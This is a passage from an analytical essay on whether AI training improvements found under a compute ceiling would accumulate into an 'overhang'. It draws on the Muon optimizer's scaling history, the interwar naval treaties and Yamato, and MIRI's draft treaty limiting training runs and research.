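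In tests on five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Moonshot then used this version of Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Only about 2.2 billion of the parameters are used for each token, so training took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP.

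Partway through training, at 1.2 trillion tokens, the team compared Moonlight with a copy trained with AdamW. Moonlight's lower loss clearly helped on programming problems, where it scored 37.2% against the copy's 29.3% on the HumanEval test, and on competition mathematics (19.8% against 16.1%). The two were almost equal on MMLU, and the AdamW copy did better on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

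The next problem appeared while Moonshot was developing Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes an earlier training run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, soon passed 1,000. Scores that high often make the loss jump and sometimes ruin a run. Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. Capping the scores, a common remedy, still let the numbers they were computed from grow, and a common way of normalising those numbers was incompatible with the model's type of attention.

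Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) after every update. If the score S is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the two weight matrices that produce it, typically multiplying each by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it would halve both matrices, bringing the score back to 100. In Kimi K2, the highest scores stayed at the cap for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell without further adjustment. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in loss, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 40 times Moonlight's training compute.

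Moonshot published the K2 report in July 2025, five months after its first Muon paper and less than a year after the speed records. Other developers later adopted Muon. NVIDIA lists GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's rescaling with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2.

### Weak baselines

Other optimizers had looked just as promising. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten, including Muon. Their developers reported training 1.4 to 3 times as fast as with AdamW, and eight of the ten claimed a factor of 2. Yet almost all large models still used AdamW.

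Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers used the settings from GPT-3's recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear up to twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned version of it.

To compare the methods fairly, the team tuned 11 optimizers, including AdamW, separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this for models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, retuning only the sensitive settings in the cases that needed more compute. They then fitted formulas to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, they also ran a full search at that size, and the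 predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Each model trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

None of the new optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The most accurate earlier claim was the 1.4-times speedup reported for SOAP, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia gave no significant speedup in models below 500 million parameters, though its inventors had reported that it was twice as fast. Wen and colleagues traced the reported advantage to code that didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low.

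The ranking of optimizers could also change during a run, because their loss curves crossed as the learning rate came down. The team therefore recommends comparing only finished runs. Moonshot didn't do this when it compared Moonlight with a copy trained with AdamW, as neither model had finished training.

Researchers can find out that a baseline is weak without large runs. The biggest runs in the study took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a ceiling of 10²² FLOP would have allowed all of them. Researchers who expected a ceiling to last for years would have plenty of time to check baselines, although they might still have an incentive to publish impressive comparisons.

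### Whether Muon's gain shrinks

Wen and colleagues also found that the advantage of the best optimizers shrank as models grew. Muon's speedup over AdamW was up to 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters but about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, with eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the AdamW model. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

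Moonshot's gain of 1.9 for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters is much larger, but the two results are close in terms of loss. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, by Moonshot's fitted curve, gains of 1.1 and 1.9 differ by less than 3% in loss. Slightly worse settings for either optimizer could produce a difference of that size.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer the most convincing explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With those rules, Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but without them its advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. Settings that suit a small model can become steadily worse in larger ones, which makes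 Muon's gain appear to shrink with scale even when it would be constant with proper tuning.

Both results can therefore be correct, because each team measured a whole recipe, including its settings and its version of AdamW, and the recipes differed. Moonshot's AdamW baseline was probably weaker, although Moonshot had searched for good settings, and Wen's team may have used worse settings for Muon in its largest models. The amount of training text is a less likely explanation. Moonshot used roughly the Chinchilla amount, but Muon's speedup in Wen's smaller models rose with more text, so longer runs should have helped Muon. Qiu and colleagues accept that the different set-ups make the results hard to reconcile fully. They also consider Moonshot's rescaling rule incorrect, which suggests that a method can succeed at very large scale before anyone has found the best way to scale it.

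Moonshot's fitted curves also imply that Muon's gain declines slightly with scale. The exponents are 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, so the gain falls by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. Over a 10,000-fold increase, a gain of 1.9 would become about 1.4. Each curve was fitted to only five model sizes, so the difference between the exponents could easily be noise.

Newer experiments mostly support a roughly constant gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports that Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach a chosen loss (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63), with nearly identical exponents. A modified Muon raised the gain to 2.01. In theory, the gain might grow with scale. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found an exponent of 0.31 for a Muon-like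 rule and 0.16 for an AdamW-like rule in a simplified mathematical model. The model leaves out much of what happens in a real network, and the near-equal exponents in actual language models are a reason not to apply it directly. Ramani and Jain treat what happens at scale as an open question.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the largest direct comparison among these studies. It tested two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion (8 billion active) trained on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its lead increased when each training step used more text. The forecast by Wen's team for 7 billion parameters now looks too pessimistic, although these models have a different architecture and the results don't give a compute-equivalent gain. That forecast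 also relied on small runs, which can lead researchers to reject ideas that work as well as accept ones that don't.

Measuring time instead of FLOP can cause the same mistake. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models at equal training time. The Muon code took up more than half of that time. In Moonshot's large runs, the optimizer's share was usually 1% to 3%. Muon's extra arithmetic depends on the size of the matrices, so its share shrinks when each step processes more text. Larger scale doesn't guarantee that Muon saves time, however. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which tested image and video-style generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon eventually reached a lower loss at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

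For Muon, a reasonable central estimate is a roughly constant gain of about 1.4 times across scales. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that AdamW's advantage over an older optimizer was about the same at every scale they tested. Even if developers didn't use Muon until a ceiling lifted, adopting it then would multiply the jump by only about 1.4, which is small compared with a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in compute.

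### Gains that reverse

Data filtering offers a clearer case of a gain that can turn into a loss. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and keep only the text that seems useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample from the archive, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes.

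The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough. With a 15-million-parameter model, it looked unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, it overtook all five after enough training, and did so sooner in larger models.

Large models could even learn from text that seems worthless. Adding pages with their words in random order hurt the smallest model. A model of 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, unless they made up almost 90% of the text. The shuffled pages still contain information about which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues offer much the same explanation as Patel and Han, that a large model has capacity to spare for poor text.

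These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. With a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Extending the trend to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, the team estimated that the unfiltered archive would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP, compared with their figure of near 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current pretraining runs. The estimate requires a 24,000-fold extrapolation in the amount of text, and the experiments didn't include mixture-of-experts models or training after pretraining.

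Filters would therefore probably still help in the first runs after a ceiling lifted, but the best filter might be less strict. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, keeps about 1% of the archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens, which is less than a quarter of the text used for Kimi K2. A developer that had tuned a strict filter in small runs would have to loosen it or find more text elsewhere, and could lose some of its gain from better data, as Patel and Han warned. Many filters score each page and keep those above a threshold, so loosening one is easy, but finding the right threshold would take more experiments.

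Muon's advantage may also reverse after pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples to make it more useful. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW models did better after fine-tuning once pretraining had used enough text. In larger models, AdamW took the lead at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. A small test that measured only pretraining loss would not have shown this reversal.

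Moonshot's results suggest the opposite. Moonshot fine-tuned the half-trained Moonlight and its AdamW copy, and the model that used Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the one that used AdamW for both on all four tests, including MMLU (55.7% to 52.0%). Moonlight had by then been trained on more than 500 tokens per active parameter, so too little text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reversal may depend on the architecture or the fine-tuning data, and it needs testing in more large models before anyone treats it as a general rule.

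### Faults that appear only in large runs

An idea with a steady gain can still fail if it makes a large run unstable. How much this matters under a ceiling depends on the smallest run that reveals the fault. Moonshot's reports give a rough idea for Muon:

| Fault | Model in which Moonshot demonstrated it | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Updates too small in large matrices | 0.8 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
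| Weights that keep growing | 0.8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Exploding attention scores | 53 billion parameters, 9 billion active | Unpublished |

The FLOP figures are calculated from the model sizes and token counts. A ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP would have allowed the demonstration in the top row but not the one in the second row. Researchers might have noticed the growing weights in a smaller model, but they would have had less reason to look for them.

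Researchers can sometimes find a fault in a very large model without a very large training run. A FLOP limit restricts the product of model size and amount of training text, so they can train a big model briefly. Under a ceiling of 10²² FLOP, they could have trained the 53-billion-parameter model on about 185 billion tokens. That may well have been enough to expose the problem, because the model's attention scores rose quickly. Researchers would still need enough chips to hold the model, and short runs wouldn't reveal faults that develop late in training.

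Researchers can also predict some faults by measuring what happens inside small models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examined the formula Muon uses to even out the strengths of the directions in each update. Each round multiplies the strength of a very weak direction by about 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by at most about 485. A direction that starts at 0.01 ends up near the others, but one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05, so the model learns very little from it.

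The study measured these strengths in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers they fell slowly as models grew, roughly as model size to the power −0.25. In some late layers the exponent reached −0.96, which implies strengths about 80 times smaller in a model 100 times larger. The usual five rounds would then fail in those layers at frontier scale. Moonshot had tried ten rounds in its 2025 experiments and seen no improvement, so an ordinary comparison of losses did not reveal the problem. DeepSeek-V4 now uses a more accurate sequence of ten formulas.

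This kind of work would be especially useful under a ceiling, because developers could use it to learn what to change before they train a large model. But someone has to know which quantity to measure. The attention problem involved a different part of the network, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* also found that one type of layer in its hybrid models trained better with AdamW. A developer that moved directly from small runs to an enormous one would probably meet some faults that nobody had thought to look for.

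### How large a stock could survive

Defenders of the overhang argument can accept that most ideas fail, because small experiments are cheap and even a low survival rate leaves a useful stock if there are enough ideas. Of the ten optimizers on Wen's list, Muon was the notable exception that had been used to train a major model when the team wrote. SOAP and others may follow, so one in ten is a cautious guess at the survival rate for ideas of this kind.

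Suppose researchers collect 100 promising ideas under a compute ceiling and ten of them work in large runs. If each of the ten has a gain of 1.2, the gains multiply to about 6. If each is as good as Muon, at 1.4, they multiply to about 29. The actual figure would probably be lower, because combined gains often fall well short of the product. Even a factor of 3 would be worth having for a developer whose next run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

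Finding the ten would take compute as well. Testing all 100 ideas at the scale of DeepSeek's retest of multi-token prediction would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a final run of 10²⁵. If careful small experiments had already narrowed the list to 20, the tests would take about a third of the final run's compute. Work on baselines and scaling rules before a ceiling lifts therefore has a large effect on how quickly researchers can use the stock of ideas afterwards.

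Muon's history also suggests that adapting a good idea takes months. Once Moonshot understood each fault, its additions were simple: a term that shrinks the weights, a scaling factor for the updates and a rule for limiting attention scores. This is strong evidence that an idea from small runs can be useful without years of redevelopment.

But Moonshot worked under favourable conditions. It was adapting one optimizer that already looked promising, and no compute ceiling stopped it from scaling up in steps, from 1.5 billion parameters to 16 billion, 53 billion and then a trillion. Developers whose ceiling has just lifted might have dozens of untested ideas to adapt at once. If a large run became unstable, they would have to find out which idea or combination was responsible. They would probably put only the safest ideas into their first large model and add others in later ones. Much of the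 gain from these ideas would then arrive over a year or more, while the extra compute would take effect in the first run.

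## Limits on warship size, 1922 to 1936, and the search for historical parallels

Nobody has imposed a strict compute ceiling and then lifted it, so there is no direct evidence of how fast developers would catch up. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for examples in the history of other technologies and found no good ones. Readers then proposed one from the 1920s and 1930s, when five countries limited the size of their battleships.

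### Several hundred graphs

Heninger looked for cases in which a technology improved along a clear trend until something outside it, such as a law or a war, stopped progress. The technology's main input had to keep improving during the pause, as chips might during a pause in AI. When the pause ended, progress had to speed up until it rejoined the old trend.

He went through 135 entries in a database of technology costs and output and 21 case studies of sudden technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

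The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and hardly moved until 1963. In that period engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years, but didn't quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier.

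He rejected the other candidates. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the cause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes to work at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. He couldn't find comparable costs for alcohol production from before and after US Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. He also expects a pause to drive away investors and skilled staff and to slow chip improvement by reducing demand, as *Against "argument from overhang risk"* does. He still considers an overhang plausible, but expects AI progress after a ban to resume at its old rate or more slowly.

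The survey is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. Heninger doesn't report how many of the pauses had outside causes, and only those pauses test the argument. He also looked for better inputs, but a stock of untested ideas could build up without them.

### What readers objected to

One reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that most technologies are limited by the pace of research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. Heninger's point about demand is a partial answer, but it applies less to a ceiling that covers only training runs, because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models.

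Another reader disputed Heninger's use of nuclear power as an example. Heninger had observed that supporters of lighter regulation hope for reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas the trend of the 1960s would imply a millionfold saving by now. The reader replied that engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster later. This is a good example of ideas that accumulate but take time to apply.

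The naval treaties came up in the same discussion. A commenter tallied American aircraft carriers, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-size one, and found that the total rose from 7.3 at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of the great powers' navies and saw possible catch-up in the United States and perhaps Italy, but not elsewhere. The naval-history blogger Bean persuaded him that the data were unreliable because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger added that a navy's tonnage mostly reflects the international situation.

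The size of individual ships is a closer parallel to a limit on each training run than total tonnage, which is a poor test because it measures how many ships a country bought. Historians know the sizes of individual ships fairly well.

### What the treaties limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It also capped each country's total tonnage and, with a few exceptions, banned work on new battleships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936.

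The Washington Treaty did not restrict research or design. It required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments".

The tonnage figure left out fuel, so it didn't match what any ship weighed at sea, which made cheating easier. Bean, who writes the blog Naval Gazing, estimates in the comments on *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) that a navy could hide an excess of about 30%. Italy's battleship Littorio, begun in 1934, was about 15% over the limit. Japan reported its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they weighed about 11,000. Violations of this size would hardly matter under a compute ceiling, since even the Transformer's advantage over older networks only about doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

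### Research under the limits

Japan did the most to prepare for larger ships. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), which draws on the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga's archive, describes his September 1929 sketch for a 62,000-ton battleship with nine 45-centimetre guns. Japan began building Yamato eight years later, with a design weight of 64,000 tons and nine 46-centimetre guns.

The idea of a much bigger battleship was older than the limit, so this case fits the overhang argument less well than it first appears to. Before the Washington Treaty, Japan had already planned four battleships of about 47,000 tons with 46-centimetre guns, which it cancelled because of the treaty. Britain had designed very large ships too, and Hiraga had fairly accurate drawings of them. Research during the pause mostly concerned how to build such a ship.

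From 1929 to 1934, Warship Projects reports, this research concentrated on the arrangement of the guns, diesel engines and the shape of the hull. The navy used smaller ships as test beds:

- **Guns.** Successive classes of heavy cruiser tried different layouts. In one, the turrets stood so far apart that firing them together bent the light hull and scattered the shells. A later layout moved the stress to the turret mountings, and turrets jammed until engineers fixed the fault.
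- **Engines.** The support ship Taigei, built in 1933, tested large diesels and electric welding, which can save weight. The engines gave about 14,000 horsepower instead of the expected 30,000, and the hull cracked because of poor welding.
- **Hull and superstructure.** Engineers towed models in tanks and ran trials on Hiei, an old battlecruiser. When the navy rebuilt Hiei, it also tried out the tower and the equipment for aiming guns that it planned for the new battleships.

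The plans depended heavily on the diesels. In April 1935 the designers compared a 68,000-ton ship driven by steam and diesel with a 60,000-ton ship driven by diesel alone, which would have been two knots slower. Taigei's engine troubles helped persuade the navy to return to steam shortly before it settled the final design in March 1937. Without the test ship, Japan might have put a faulty engine under thick armour, where it would have been extremely difficult to replace.

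Some of the lighter designs were dangerous. The naval staff kept asking for more weapons on smaller hulls, and the designer Kikuo Fujimoto tried to provide them. One of the resulting ships, the torpedo boat Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934. A typhoon in 1935 cracked the hulls of several other ships, many of them designed by Fujimoto. Years of work on fitting more into less weight had produced methods that sometimes made ships unsafe in bad weather, and a 64,000-ton ship had less need of those methods.

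Britain also prepared, but for a ship within the limit. According to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*, work on the class began in 1933 because the pause would end on 1 January 1937 and the navy wanted to start building that day.

### The ships that followed

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which therefore lapsed at the end of 1936. In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The new treaty kept the 35,000-ton size limit until 1942 but allowed members to exceed it if an outsider did. Members also had to send each other a new ship's main particulars at least four months before starting work.

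In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan about reports that it was building ships over the limits. They received no assurance, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it didn't intend to go above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938).

| Battleship | Country | Work began | Tons, without fuel | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
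| Littorio | Italy | October 1934 | 40,100 | 1940 |
| King George V | Britain | January 1937 | 35,000 (nominal) | December 1940 |
| North Carolina | United States | October 1937 | 35,000 (nominal) | April 1941 |
| Yamato | Japan | November 1937 | 64,000 | December 1941 |
| Sovetsky Soyuz | Soviet Union | July 1938 | 58,200 (1941 design) | Never |
| Lion | Britain | July 1939 | 40,600 | Never |
| Iowa | United States | June 1940 | 45,000 | February 1943 |

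Only Japan made a large jump in ship size as soon as the treaty lapsed, to 1.8 times the old limit. It had a design ready and began building Yamato ten months later and a sister ship, Musashi, the following March. But Yamato did not enter service until nearly five years after the limit ended. The United States took three and a half years to begin a 45,000-ton ship.

### Stored designs or rearmament

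The clearest case of a stored improvement, though a smaller one, is Japan's Mogami cruisers. Japan gave them fifteen 15.5-centimetre guns because the 1930 treaty restricted cruisers with larger ones, but built them so that heavier guns would fit. From 1939 it replaced the original guns with ten 20.3-centimetre ones. Fujimoto also wanted to replace the new battleships' 18-inch guns with 20-inch ones between 1941 and 1946, but Japan never did.

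Designing Yamato before the treaty lapsed probably saved Japan a few years. According to Navypedia, there were 24 designs from 1934 and 1935, and the navy had settled the main features by October 1935. If the designers had waited for the treaty to lapse, Japan could hardly have started building in 1937. This was a real effect of research under a limit, but it brought forward only two ships.

Increased funding accounts for far more of the growth in fleets. In May 1938, after Japan invaded China, the US Congress authorised a 20% larger navy and $1.09 billion to pay for it. Most of the carriers that impressed Heninger's commenter were within or close to the Washington Treaty's limit of 27,000 tons. The Essex class, which supplied most of the new full-size carriers, weighed 27,100 tons. Bean pointed out that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan.

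The commenter had a better argument about aircraft, which the treaties did not limit and which improved enormously between the wars. Building more carriers later made these improvements more valuable. But navies were already flying the new aircraft from their existing carriers, so most of the improvements were in use before the expansion began.

The pause also slowed rearmament. In 1926 a member of Parliament warned that Britain had five plants for making armour plate, when one could supply all the cruisers it was allowed until 1931. The government replied that it had taken steps to keep the plants and their technical staff (Hansard, 1926), but Bean thinks the long pause still did terrible damage to Britain's private battleship builders. Japanese yards stayed busy with cruisers, carriers and submarines (U.S. Naval Institute, 1951). Under a compute ceiling, AI companies would probably be more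 like the Japanese yards, because they could keep their staff and data centres busy with smaller runs.

### How far the parallel holds

Like a compute ceiling, the naval limits restricted the size of each unit but left research below that size free. Engineers tested parts of a bigger design on smaller ships, found serious faults and had plans ready when the limit ended. This supports both the idea that a stock of research can build up under a limit and the objection that some of it will fail.

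Japan had to extrapolate much less far to design Yamato than AI developers would when a compute ceiling lifts. Yamato was less than twice the size of ships Japan already had and roughly six times the size of the cruisers Japan used as test beds, while compute could rise a thousandfold or more.

Naval architects could also predict more from small-scale tests than AI developers can. A ship model at 1/25 scale, towed at a fifth of the ship's speed, makes the same pattern of waves in miniature. Architects can calculate the ship's resistance from the force measured on the model, allowing separately for friction. AI developers have no comparable law for predicting which abilities a larger AI model will have or whether a new optimizer will become unstable. Japan's engineers still misjudged welding, diesels and stability, so AI developers should expect more surprises than those engineers had.

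Yamato took four years to build, but a large training run takes months, so a developer could use stored ideas much sooner after a limit ended. Governments would have less time to notice and respond. Japan kept the size of Yamato's guns secret even through four years of construction, and American intelligence still wrongly credited the ship with 16-inch guns in July 1945, after it had sunk.

The naval surge is hard to attribute to the limit alone because war was approaching. Japan left the treaty to build a stronger fleet, and its rivals spent more in response. A compute ceiling might end for similar reasons. Stored ideas would then reach large training runs just as governments and companies were spending much more on chips, and the effects of the two would be as hard to separate as they are for the navies of the 1930s.

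## A draft treaty that limits both training and research

The naval treaties limited the size of ships but left designers free to plan larger ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would limit both the size of AI training runs and much of the research that improves them. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

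### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models from before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China at the data centre must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's Whitelist. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause.

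The agreement lets people keep using the models they already have, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It requires owners to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute of some near-frontier models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, so hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. MIRI calls these thresholds a gamble. The bet is that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods known when the agreement starts, or with 10²² FLOP and whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards.

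### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for doing it anyway.

One is steady progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, inspectors must be able to find clusters a third the size of the previous year's to get the same assurance. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement starts would take 10²² FLOP a little over four years later, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. Eventually home computers would be enough. The team is unsure that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

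How urgent this is depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, including their training after pretraining, and estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At that rate, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 13 to 20 months. At a factor of 1.7 a year, which the nanochat comparison suggested for small models, it would take almost nine years.

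The team also worries about sudden leaps. It cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that kind could make the limits too high before inspectors noticed. Its last reason is that approaches other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute, so a limit on large training runs would offer little protection against them.

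All three arguments concern what someone could build while the ceiling is in place. But the same research would also add to what developers could use if the ceiling were lifted, except for methods that need little compute anyway.

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites to avoid monitoring, better chip manufacturing and better AI chips. The technical body classes each activity as either banned or controlled, which means it can continue under monitoring. Governments must prevent banned research and may not fund it, host it, teach it or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

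The wording on training methods has become narrower. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, covered any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models. The November 2025 text covers only methods that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3 saves less than a quarter of the compute, which is hardly dramatic, so researchers could argue that work on it is legal. The team's notes to the same article are stricter: the ban needs to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Negotiators would have to settle this, because researchers could otherwise legally build up a stock of many small ideas.

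### What would shrink a stock of ideas and what would build one

The research ban would probably do the most to keep the stock small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, the agreement's lead author, guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Criminal penalties would deter researchers, and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The ban on publishing and teaching would reduce the stock further, because researchers who can't read one another's work would repeat experiments and miss useful combinations.

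Other articles of the treaty would limit the chip overhang. The ban on research into better chips would slow the growth of computing power, and the coalition could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues include the cap to stop a country from stockpiling chips, then withdrawing from the treaty and racing to superintelligence.

Several parts of the agreement leave room for ideas to build up. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, and owners may keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster could complete about 500 runs of 10²² FLOP in ten years. Two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from papers that used less than 10²² FLOP in total. Using the cluster to look for better training methods might well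 be illegal, but researchers wouldn't have to hide the training itself.

Legal research could add to the stock too. Controlled research continues under supervision, and a method developed for robots may also work for language models. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and to share the reports with the coalition. Over ten years, these reports could become a catalogue of promising methods that nobody is allowed to use. The coalition would know better than anyone how large the stock was, but a leak or a sudden end to the agreement could release much of it at once.

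The Whitelist is the part of the treaty most likely to turn discoveries into an overhang. Monitored runs may use methods from before the agreement, but MIRI would treat any later method as evidence of illegal research. A useful method discovered in the agreement's third year would therefore stay out of every legal run above 10²² FLOP unless the technical body approved it. If the agreement ended suddenly, developers could start using such methods in large runs and get the full gain at once.

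The Whitelist also makes the stock harder to measure. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring of medium-sized runs to keep the technical body somewhat up to date with algorithmic progress. But if developers obey the rules, those runs contain no new methods, so testing the resulting models would reveal little about what researchers had found. The technical body could learn more by testing reported discoveries itself, one at a time, in runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets it authorise exceptions for safety evaluations but doesn't describe such a programme.

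### How the halt could end

The draft leaves the conditions for lifting the limits open to debate but suggests several:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
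- a single AI project under global monitoring, which would proceed with caution

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. If the halt ended this way, the overhang would matter much less, because one supervised project could introduce the stored ideas gradually and test each one. If the research ban also slowed alignment research, as a critic of the draft fears, these conditions would take longer to meet, and ideas would have more time to accumulate.

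The team admits that the agreement may not last as long as necessary. Countries outside it might build superintelligence, or a member might run a secret project. Leaders could then have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The overhang argument depends on this kind of ending. Governments would want the most capable model as soon as possible and would have little patience for testing ideas one by one.

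The rules on changing the limits may also make a gradual end less likely. The technical body can propose a higher threshold, but either the United States or China can veto it. The veto protects the limits from short-term pressure, but it could also force a government that wants a higher threshold to either accept the existing one or withdraw from the treaty.

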